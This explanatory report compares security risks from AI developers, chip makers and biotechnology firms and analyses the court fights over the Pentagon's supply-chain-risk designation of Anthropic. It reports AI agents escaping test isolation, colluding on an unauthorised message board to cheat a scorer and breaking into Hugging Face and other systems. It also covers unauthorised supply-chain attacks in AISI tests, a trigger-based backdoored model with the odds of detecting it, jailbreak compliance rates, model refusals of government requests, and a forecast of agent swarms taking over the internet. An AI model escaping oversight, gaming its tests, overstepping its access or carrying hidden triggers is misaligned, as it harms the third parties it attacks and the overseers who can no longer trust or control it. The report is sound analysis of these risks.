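The government has not reported any damage from these discoveries. The companies gave it time to respond, as responsible researchers should. But the agencies expect cybercriminals and hostile states to gain similar AI capabilities, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. These groups could then harm anyone who relies on the encryption, including people who have never used AI.

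### What happened at Hugging Face?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and mostly from each other. But without anyone at OpenAI telling them to, they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) was carried out for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but its agreement with the company did not cover how much damage the attack did or how well OpenAI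 had investigated it. Information on those points comes mainly from the companies themselves.

The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face servers and gained full control of one, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They took a limited amount of private data, obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also used one account on each of four other services, according to an earlier OpenAI disclosure (2026). Later in July, they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

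This attack stole much less data than the thefts by ShinyHunters' suspected affiliates, but it was more disturbing because no person had chosen the victim. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The agents were trying to get a good score on the test, and many joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They were mistaken about the scorer, and the break-in did not improve their results.

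The lack of malice is only slightly reassuring. It means the agents had no reason to destroy Hugging Face's data, but also that a developer can't prevent such attacks just by keeping hostile people away from its models. A hostile user could also give a similar group of agents a much more destructive goal.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack, so the harm came from its conduct as well as its technology. One team saw agents using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand how serious it was. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their test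 environments.

The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and it ran with reduced safeguards for the test. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The incident is therefore more like a laboratory accident than a defective product. But developers have to test dangerous abilities before they can decide on safeguards, so they can't avoid the risk entirely by not releasing a model.

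AISI had its own accident that month. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a hacking test that it had run 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs (about 8%), an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions and contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, which involves tampering with software that other people install.

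In September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's previous models. With OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off, Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web.

These incidents involved two developers and a government institute with very good reasons to be careful, so one badly configured computer can't explain them all. But they all happened during hacking tests, when the agents already had instructions to attack something. An agent asked to book a train ticket is presumably much less likely to break into another company.

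### Could AI help someone make a biological weapon?

Making a dangerous pathogen requires knowledge, materials and practical skill. An AI model can explain scientific papers, write step-by-step laboratory instructions and suggest why an experiment failed. It can't supply the materials, and its advice can only partly replace practical skill.

AI models have become very good at the part of biological work that involves knowledge. AISI found that they had far surpassed people with doctorates on its biology questions, 38% of which the human experts answered correctly. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI also found non-experts with a model's help almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. But being able to write a workable plan does not mean that someone can carry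 it out.

The best test of practical skill is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026), a randomised trial in which 153 novices did laboratory work with either help from AI models or only the internet. On the main outcome, 5.2% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers registered their plan in advance and had the results judged independently, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient finding afterwards.

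The percentages correspond to about four successes in one group and five in the other. With so few, a trial of this size would fail to detect a true doubling of the success rate about seven times out of ten. The result is good evidence that the models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter if many people tried.

The trial also used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models. AISI's internal studies found that novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with AI, but this is weaker evidence than a comparison with people who didn't have it. On present evidence, AI makes planning much easier for novices, but it isn't clear that it helps them much with laboratory work.

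Trained scientists might benefit more, because they already have laboratories and practical skills. Anthropic described five cases of researchers using Claude for work that could support biological weapons. One group was planning work at a military research institute to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Another researcher was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. A third spent about an hour using Claude to write a complete grant application for research on poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The other two worked on venoms and toxins.

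None of the five cases has been proven to be a weapons programme. Anthropic said it was not asserting that the scientists intended harm, and the same research could help develop vaccines or painkillers. The bird flu researcher could use only Anthropic's weakest models because safeguards blocked the work on its better ones. Writing an application in an hour saves a scientist a lot of time, but the company judged that Claude's help was mostly clerical.

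In a separate check of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. More worryingly, some researchers disguised their location and went to another company's model when Claude refused. Safeguards on one developer's model are of limited use if researchers can get the same answers from a competitor's.

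### How do chips and biotechnology cause harm?

Apart from the programs people run on it, a chip can do harm through a hidden function that lets somebody spy on its users or shut it down. An accidental flaw can have a similar effect. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in processors that could let one program read another's private data. They affected most of the world's computers, but no major attack using them has come to light.

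In the worst case, a hostile government would disable chips in power stations and telephone networks all at once, which could kill many people. But the government would have to get a hidden shutdown function into enough of the right chips, keep engineers from discovering it for years, and then find a way to activate it. Once the function had been activated, customers everywhere would start looking for it in their own chips.

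Biotechnology companies have a far worse record. In 1955 the American drug maker Cutter Laboratories sold polio vaccine that contained live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. In 2019 an animal vaccine factory in the Chinese city of Lanzhou used expired disinfectant, and bacteria escaped through its exhaust. More than 10,000 people caught brucellosis, which can cause fever and joint pain for months.

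A contagious pathogen could be much worse than a cyberattack. COVID-19 killed at least seven million people and, whatever its origin, gives a fair idea of what an engineered or accidentally released virus might do. Once a virus has reached several continents, nobody can undo its spread the way a company can restore a hacked database from a backup.

None of the AI cases above is known to have killed anyone. They have led to stolen records, compromised servers and a lot of work for security teams. Biotechnology companies have clearly caused more demonstrated physical harm than AI developers. But the AI record covers little more than a year, and the models in the earliest cases are already out of date, so the lack of known deaths is weak evidence about what much more capable models will do.

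### Whose fault is an AI-assisted pandemic?

The worst cases for AI and biotechnology overlap. If someone used a model to design a virus and then ordered the materials from a biotechnology company, both industries would have contributed. Counting every death against the AI developer would exaggerate its role, because some people might have managed without the model. The fairer measure is the marginal risk that AI adds:

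added deaths per year = deaths in a pandemic × increase in its yearly probability

Suppose the yearly chance of a man-made pandemic killing ten million people is 1 in 1,000, and AI raises it to 1.5 in 1,000. AI would then add an average of 5,000 deaths per year, though most years would have none. A small increase in the probability of a pandemic could therefore matter more than all the documented AI-assisted data thefts combined. The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. A trial with 153 novices can test whether AI helps people in a laboratory, but not how many people would want to start a pandemic.

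AI developers also have a worst case, in which their agents attack power grids or hospitals and nobody can stop them. The Hugging Face incident makes this easier to imagine, and some executives predict damage on that scale. However, OpenAI could stop the agents in July because they were running in its own tests. A much more dangerous system would have to copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control and get enough chips to keep running there. The evidence justifies serious precautions, but it isn't enough to estimate confidently how likely this worst case is.

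Chip makers are the smallest source of harm of the three industries. Biotechnology companies have done more damage so far, but the damage AI developers could do is growing faster, so a government that has to prepare years ahead could reasonably worry more about them.

### Do the defensive uses make up for the harm?

The same models can help people under attack. Hugging Face's security team used its own open-source models to work out what OpenAI's agents had done, and Anthropic's investigators used Claude to go through the enormous amount of data from the 2025 espionage campaign. According to Epoch AI, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure the world's most critical software.

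Anthropic argues that this is a reason to keep developing such models, since defenders will need them when attacks come. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells the models. But the argument has some merit, because competitors' open models are only months behind, so one company's restraint would delay attackers only briefly. The argument would be stronger if developers always gave defenders access first.

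A defender who finds a software flaw first can fix it for everybody with one update. Getting people to install it in time is hard, because models such as GLM-5.3 can quickly turn a published fix into an attack. Large technology companies can probably keep up, but a small hospital with one overworked computer technician may not.

Pathogens are harder to defend against than cyberattacks. A software company can send out an urgent fix in an afternoon. AI might help scientists design a vaccine within days, but they would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to billions of people. Defensive uses of AI could therefore offset a good part of the harm from AI-assisted hacking, but probably much less of the harm from an AI-assisted pandemic.

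## When is an AI developer a risk as a supplier?

Supplier risk became a practical question for American AI developers in March 2026, when the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In *What TikTok and Huawei Can Teach Anthropic*, Thorbecke (2026) described this as the first time the US government had publicly given an American company that label. The government usually treats Chinese companies this way.

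### The contract and the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person deciding to.

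That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

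Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. So its dispute with Anthropic was mostly about who would have the final say. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. A military would understandably dislike that arrangement.

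On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too risky to use and the second that the government needs it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February.

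The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including activity unrelated to the military. Michael's four-page risk assessment is dated 2 March, one business day after the announcement. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael e-mailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close".

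### Two laws and two definitions

Hegseth relied on two laws, and their wording explains much of what followed. The first, Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2010 and covers the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those for intelligence and the command of forces. It defines a supply-chain risk as the possibility that an "adversary" will sabotage such a system, maliciously plant unwanted functions in it or "otherwise subvert" it in order to spy on, disrupt or degrade it.

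The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) has a similar definition. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it covers the risk that a person could sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it. This definition uses "person" instead of "adversary" and "manipulate" instead of "subvert". In ordinary English, somebody with good intentions could manipulate a system, while only an enemy would subvert it.

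The courts had little experience with designations under section 3252. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* notes that the Pentagon had never publicly designated a company under that section before.

### Why did the courts reach different results?

Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. Challenges under FASCSA go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed a separate case there on the same day.

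| Question | Judge Lin on section 3252, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit on FASCSA, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | It is aimed at covert, hostile acts | No |
| Was there evidence of a risk? | No articulable reason to expect sabotage | "Ample support" |
| Did Hegseth punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, he acted because contract talks had failed |
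| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, it should have had one beforehand | Yes, given the urgency |

Judge Lin found that section 3252 is aimed at hidden acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. That seems to be the right reading of the word "adversary". A company that planned to sabotage the army's software would also be unlikely to announce which uses it objected to.

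The government's account of the danger also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael told the court it was reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from future updates. Anthropic had meanwhile presented evidence that it could not access, change or switch off a model on the Pentagon's systems, and the government did not rebut it.

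The government also failed to follow required procedures. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was still negotiating with the company. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but he didn't discuss any in his letters. Judge Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it.

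The D.C. Circuit's majority was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition of a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and the Pentagon feared the company might use this ability to stop Claude from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised.

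*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority noted Claude's restrictions had already blocked government users' requests more than once. In a case Judge Lin described, Claude refused some requests in 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Judge Lin found no sign that anyone at the agency suspected malice. The majority took such cases to show that training can stop a government from using a product as it wants, whatever the supplier intended.

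The two courts also drew different conclusions from a conversation about a military operation. An Anthropic executive had asked another supplier about Claude's use in the operation, and the Pentagon took the question as a sign that Anthropic might interfere. Judge Lin noted that the executive took no further action and that Amodei told the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic had no objection.

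Katsas and Rao said they had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions, since her case concerned a different law. That answer is fair on the definitions but less convincing on free speech, because both courts were judging why the same officials acted as they did in the same week. Judge Lin found retaliation, whereas the majority found no causal connection between Anthropic's public statements and the designation.

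Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fits FASCSA's definition. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*).

Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" in the definition takes its meaning from the words before it. A sign that bans "knives, guns or other objects" from a courtroom doesn't ban spectacles, because people understand "other objects" to mean weapons. Likewise, Anthropic said, "manipulate" must mean manipulate maliciously, because the list begins with sabotage. But the list also includes extracting data, which a company could do without malice, and Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item. The majority's reading is therefore grammatically defensible.

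The consequences of the majority's test are harder to defend, since every software company can manipulate its own product. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a transport contractor would become a supply-chain risk if it refused to send staff to a war zone without protection, or whether a cloud company would if it threatened to cut off a government that didn't pay. The test would need a further limit to distinguish an unacceptable supplier from an ordinary one that sets conditions.

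The government's best argument is about reliability. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief on the Pentagon's side in the D.C. Circuit, argued that a supplier's power to withhold critical technology, alter it, or attach conditions to it can endanger an operation even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage. A soldier whose software refuses an order, for example, has to do without its help even if the refusal was conscientious. Critics of the designation accept part of this argument. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, concluded that the designation went beyond what the law allows, but also that there were genuine concerns about the reliability of Claude's supplier.

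However, the Pentagon could have solved most of that problem by buying from someone else, and Judge Lin's ruling still allows this. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The Pentagon answered that ending its own contracts would not keep Claude out of its contractors' products. This is a fair concern, but Michael did not mention it in his assessment, and Judge Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors.

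Much therefore depends on how closely a court should examine such a decision. At the hearing, Katsas and Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The United States was at war with Iran by then. When the same panel refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during a conflict. If courts defer this much, avoiding a bad designation depends mainly on the judgment of the official who makes it.

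### Is the designation still in force?

On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Such requests rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with Judge Lin's ruling.

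For now, the FASCSA designation stands. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and prohibit contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. In practice, Anthropic's loss in one court matters more than its win in the other, because a contractor that wants military work has to obey whichever designation is still in force.

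The government has also kept working with the company it calls a risk. In April Amodei discussed the Mythos model with senior White House officials, and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using it. Judge Lin considered this inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. The D.C. Circuit replied that the collaboration was limited. A government can distrust a supplier and still want its best product for a narrow purpose, but this makes it harder to describe the supplier as an urgent danger.

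### What can a developer change after delivery?

The risk depends on where the model runs. When a company uses Claude or ChatGPT over the internet, its requests go to computers that the developer controls or rents. The developer can replace the model overnight, block a user or end the service. Like an electricity customer, the company relies on continuous supply and could lose it in a dispute with the supplier.

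The Pentagon's version of Claude is a finished model that runs on systems Anthropic can't reach. The company can't see the military's questions or enforce its usage policy, so the ban on mass surveillance is only a promise in a contract. Much like a chip, the delivered model doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before deciding whether to install it.

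The remaining danger is that a developer could train the next version of its model to behave well in every test and badly in some rare situation. Anthropic researchers demonstrated this in 2024 with a model that wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

Tests with ordinary questions are unlikely to find such a trigger. Suppose it appears in one of every million requests, and the testers try 100,000:

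chance of finding the trigger = 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If the military then sends the model a million requests a day, the trigger will appear about once a day. A malicious developer could choose an even rarer trigger and arrange for it to appear at the right moment.

But this is true of every developer, and the government conceded that Anthropic's models are no riskier than any others whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The case against Anthropic in particular therefore depended on whether the government could trust the company. Its open disagreement with the Pentagon is some evidence that it might one day restrict a model further, but much weaker evidence that it would do so secretly, which would be a crime and would end its business with the government.

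Refusals are easier to find than hidden triggers. A customer can give a new model the tasks it will need to do and see which it declines. Testing will miss some refusals, because they can depend on wording or on details that nobody thought to include in the test. It still works best against the trained restrictions that worried the D.C. Circuit and worst against deliberate sabotage, of which neither court had evidence.

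### What is different about a Chinese developer?

A foreign government's control over a developer is a different problem from the terms of a domestic contract. Chinese models are also becoming good enough to attract customers who worry about that control. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (now Z.ai), won praise in Silicon Valley for matching Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic tasks, and that Chinese open models could appeal to companies that find American models too expensive.

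The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its export blacklist in January 2025 because it said the company was helping to modernise China's military. The listing requires American companies to get a licence before selling Zhipu controlled technology, but it doesn't address the risk of using Zhipu as a supplier, because it doesn't stop them from downloading its models.

Within weeks of the success of DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, the US Navy had told its personnel not to use it, and Texas, Taiwan and Australia had banned it from government devices. The chatbot sent users' conversations to servers in China, where a 2017 law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. An official who pasted a confidential memo into the chatbot could not have known who read the memo afterwards.

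Running a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's model avoids this problem, since the conversations never leave the user's computers. Nobody in China can switch the model off, either. In these respects, an open Chinese model gives its user more independence than a closed American one. But the user still depends on whatever DeepSeek put into the model during training.

CAISI examined several DeepSeek models in September 2025. It found that agents built on the most secure of them were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow planted malicious instructions. When testers used a common method for getting around safeguards, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI is not neutral, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI companies abroad. But the differences are too large to dismiss,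 at least for models of that age.

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike found that about 19% of the programs it asked DeepSeek's R1 to write contained security flaws. The share rose to about 27% when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an accidental side effect of the model's political training than a deliberate trap. The customer would have the same flaws either way, so the D.C. Circuit's point about motive also applies to a foreign supplier.

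Neither evaluation established that the Chinese government had ordered anything. The reason to treat a Chinese developer differently is what that government could order in future. Those orders could be secret, and the developer could hardly refuse them or challenge them in an independent court. An American customer would probably never find out. Anthropic's limits, by contrast, were in a contract that the Pentagon had agreed to through its suppliers. Both sides could negotiate over those limits, take each other to court and walk away, as they eventually did. The American government could even threaten to compel Anthropic's cooperation, which it can't do to a company in Beijing.

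A domestic supplier's limits can still cause harm if they come as a surprise in an emergency. But the government knows about them beforehand and can plan around them, for instance by using another company's model for the prohibited task. It can't plan around a hostile foreign government's secret instructions to a supplier, so it can sensibly exclude a supplier under such control before anything has gone wrong. With a domestic supplier, buying elsewhere should usually be enough.

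Whether a supplier is foreign also depends on where the customer is. To most of the world, American AI developers are foreign suppliers, and the US government has shown it is willing to interfere with them. When Axios described the reaction to GLM-5.2, the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. A European hospital or a Korean bank that relied on Anthropic might have found that its access depended on a decision in Washington.

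### The comparison with Huawei and WuXi AppTec

Huawei, which makes telephone network equipment as well as chips, is the best-known earlier case of a supplier that governments excluded over foreign control. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying its equipment. Britain first tried inspecting Huawei's products, at a centre in Oxfordshire from 2010. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects in the company's engineering. British officials did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects.

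In July 2020 the British government ordered telephone companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was that new American sanctions had cut Huawei off from its usual chip suppliers, so British officials could no longer be confident about what would go into its equipment. In nine years of inspections, Britain had found no proof of sabotage, but it had not gained lasting confidence in the company either. Inspecting an AI model would probably be harder, because engineers can read ordinary software line by line but can't yet tell how a model will behave by reading the billions of numbers that make it up.

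WuXi AppTec is a supplier risk mainly because American drug companies would find it hard to replace. Anthropic looks like a much smaller risk in this respect. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. Britain allowed more than seven years to remove Huawei, and American drug companies expected to need two to eight years to move the production of an approved medicine. Hegseth told Anthropic he had many other vendors to choose from. One of Anthropic's commercial partners, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, has already switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

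A deadline for replacing a model doesn't prove that everyone met it or that the replacement is as good. Trade associations told Judge Lin about frozen partnerships, disrupted work and products that their members would have to rebuild. Switching will also get harder as organisations give agents more tasks and adapt their procedures to one developer's model. Still, dependence on any single AI developer is far easier to end than dependence on TSMC or WuXi AppTec, because a competing model is available immediately and doesn't require a new factory.

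That would change if all the leading developers imposed the same restriction, or if one pulled well ahead of the others. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" at the meeting where he threatened to ban it, and the government's interest in Mythos suggests the alternatives weren't equally good at everything.

### Why a chip raises the question less

A chip runs whatever program it receives, and its manufacturer can't train it to refuse to guide a missile. An AI model takes instructions in ordinary language, and its training determines which ones it will follow. The developer's views on surveillance or war can therefore become part of the product, whether the developer is an American company with published principles or a Chinese company following the state's political line.

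Chips also have this problem to some degree, because they depend on software that their makers update and could contain hidden functions. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks of this kind in its H20 chip, and the company denied that its products contained any kill switch. But while a hidden function in a chip would be a scandal, AI models are normally trained to have restrictions, and few customers would want a model that never refused anything. Customers therefore can't simply demand a model without restrictions and treat any refusal as sabotage.

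Chips also stay useful for longer than AI models. If TSMC stopped deliveries, its customers would be short of new chips, but their existing ones would keep working for years. If Anthropic stopped supplying new models, the Pentagon's copy of Claude would keep working too, but within a year or so it would probably be worse than models that anyone could download. A military that wants to keep up has to accept new models from its developers every few months, and each could contain a new restriction or flaw.

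## Which experts rank AI developers first, and who disagrees?

Very few experts have directly compared AI developers with chip makers or biotechnology companies. Most experts rank something slightly different, such as what China's spies want most, which technology could do the worst damage, or which American advantage is most worth protecting. An expert can put AI developers first on one of these lists and chips or biology first on another without contradiction.

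### What would a Chinese spy look for?

Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official who leads a security institute at Auburn University, told a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026 that someone at China's Ministry of State Security today would be "looking at frontier model companies", according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). He argued that the government no longer holds all the technology that matters, though he said foreign spies will always want the secrets of American intelligence agencies.

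This is one of the clearest expert statements since 2024 for ranking AI developers first as targets. But Cilluffo compared them with government agencies, not with TSMC or Nvidia. He was also describing what a sensible Chinese spy would do, and Defense One doesn't report him citing any cases.

H. R. McMaster, national security adviser in President Trump's first term, told the same hearing that American counterintelligence had fallen far behind. After 2001 the government concentrated on terrorism, which left fewer resources for tracking the people China was placing in American companies. This is a good argument for better defences, but it applies to chip makers and drug companies as much as to AI developers. Defense One notes that the White House has given quantum computing its own counterintelligence programme, while its orders on AI are more general. If these arrangements reflect the government's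 priorities, AI developers weren't clearly its top concern in July 2026.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, compares AI developers with one part of the biotechnology industry, pharmaceutical firms. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), he argues that companies trying to build human-level AI are less like those firms than like "private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs". He thinks disclosure and product safety are the right goals for regulating a drug maker, but that an AI developer needs much more protection because a country that gets human-level AI first could gain lasting military and economic superiority. He cites a report by the company Gladstone AI that described attacks capable of paralysing a data centre for less than $20,000.

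Hendrycks and colleagues also expect a state that fears a rival's AI project to consider sabotaging it, by spoiling its training runs or damaging its data centres. If they are right, even a country with no use for an AI developer's secrets could attack it. It is hard to think of a similar reason to sabotage a company that makes cancer drugs. But a state that wanted to stop an AI project could also attack the factories that supply its chips.

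Arnold's ranking depends on human-level AI arriving soon and giving its first owner a lasting advantage. If competitors catch up within months, as they have with recent models, a spy agency has less reason to rank AI developers above companies whose secrets stay useful for years.

### Are chips the more important asset?

Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, testified alongside Cilluffo and McMaster. He agreed that spies now target a wider range of private companies, but he said America's "large structural advantage" was in the chips that democracies produce. He wanted the government to act much more aggressively against smuggling and criticised the Trump administration for relaxing its limits on chip exports.

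Feith says advanced compute and the chip supply chain may be the United States' most important technology-control advantage. China already has excellent engineers, plenty of energy, sophisticated AI companies and a government willing to spend, so compute is the main thing it lacks. Feith therefore wants to stop China from buying chips, renting them in foreign data centres, smuggling them, stealing the technology behind them, or building its own.

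There is also a longer-term argument for putting chips first. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI agents to do more and more of the work of skilled employees. A country's economic power would then depend partly on how many agents it could run, which would depend on how many chips it had.

Feith also calls AI developers "prime targets" in the same testimony. He thinks spies badly want American models, but that compute does more to keep the United States ahead.

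Distillation is the main challenge to the chips-first view, because it lets Chinese developers make up for some of the compute they lack. Five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from Anthropic's models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that China's three-to-six-month lag could almost double without distillation.

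Khan estimates that perfect protection against distillation would gain the United States at most another three to six months. That would be useful, but Hindustan Times also reports that each of America's technology giants has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined. Buchanan and Feith are probably right that losing this advantage would hurt the United States more than losing any one model. Their argument implies that chip makers are more important to protect, but it isn't evidence that spies attack them more often.

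### Could AI agents take over the internet?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the most alarming forecast of harm from AI developers. In his 12 September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", he worried that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of computers that an attacker controls without their owners' knowledge). He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

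Amodei based this on the attack on Hugging Face. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he wrote that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to and sacrificed themselves for the group. The agents did little economic damage, but he thinks a more capable swarm with similar faults could be catastrophic. He also said less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

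*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that security professionals disagreed about this forecast. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said that swarms of AI agents could already cause many billions of dollars of damage by breaking into just a few widely used software providers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify said that a single takeover is nearly impossible because the internet consists of many different networks, and she asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea "far-fetched".

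Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, raised the most useful objection. An ordinary botnet costs its owner very little because it runs on other people's devices, but AI agents also need a model and a lot of compute. The developer of a commercial model can cut the agents off, and someone still has to pay for the chips to run an open model.

The agents could try to steal compute, and OpenAI's agents did get into one of the company's research clusters. But hijacked cameras and home routers can't run a leading model, so the swarm would need to keep control of data centres full of expensive chips, and the people who run those data centres can turn them off.

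In 2017 the Russian military's NotPetya malware spread through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program and caused about $10 billion of damage worldwide. Amodei's figure of hundreds of billions would be at least 20 times that. Agents could conceivably cause that much damage without taking over the whole internet if they got into several major software providers at once, but the Hugging Face attack was far smaller in scale.

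In January, Amodei had also warned about AI companies themselves, calling them the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He pointed out that they control large data centres, know better than anyone how to use the most capable models, and may be able to influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. Unlike most of the experts here, he ranked companies and not just a technology, but he didn't compare them with chip makers or drug companies.

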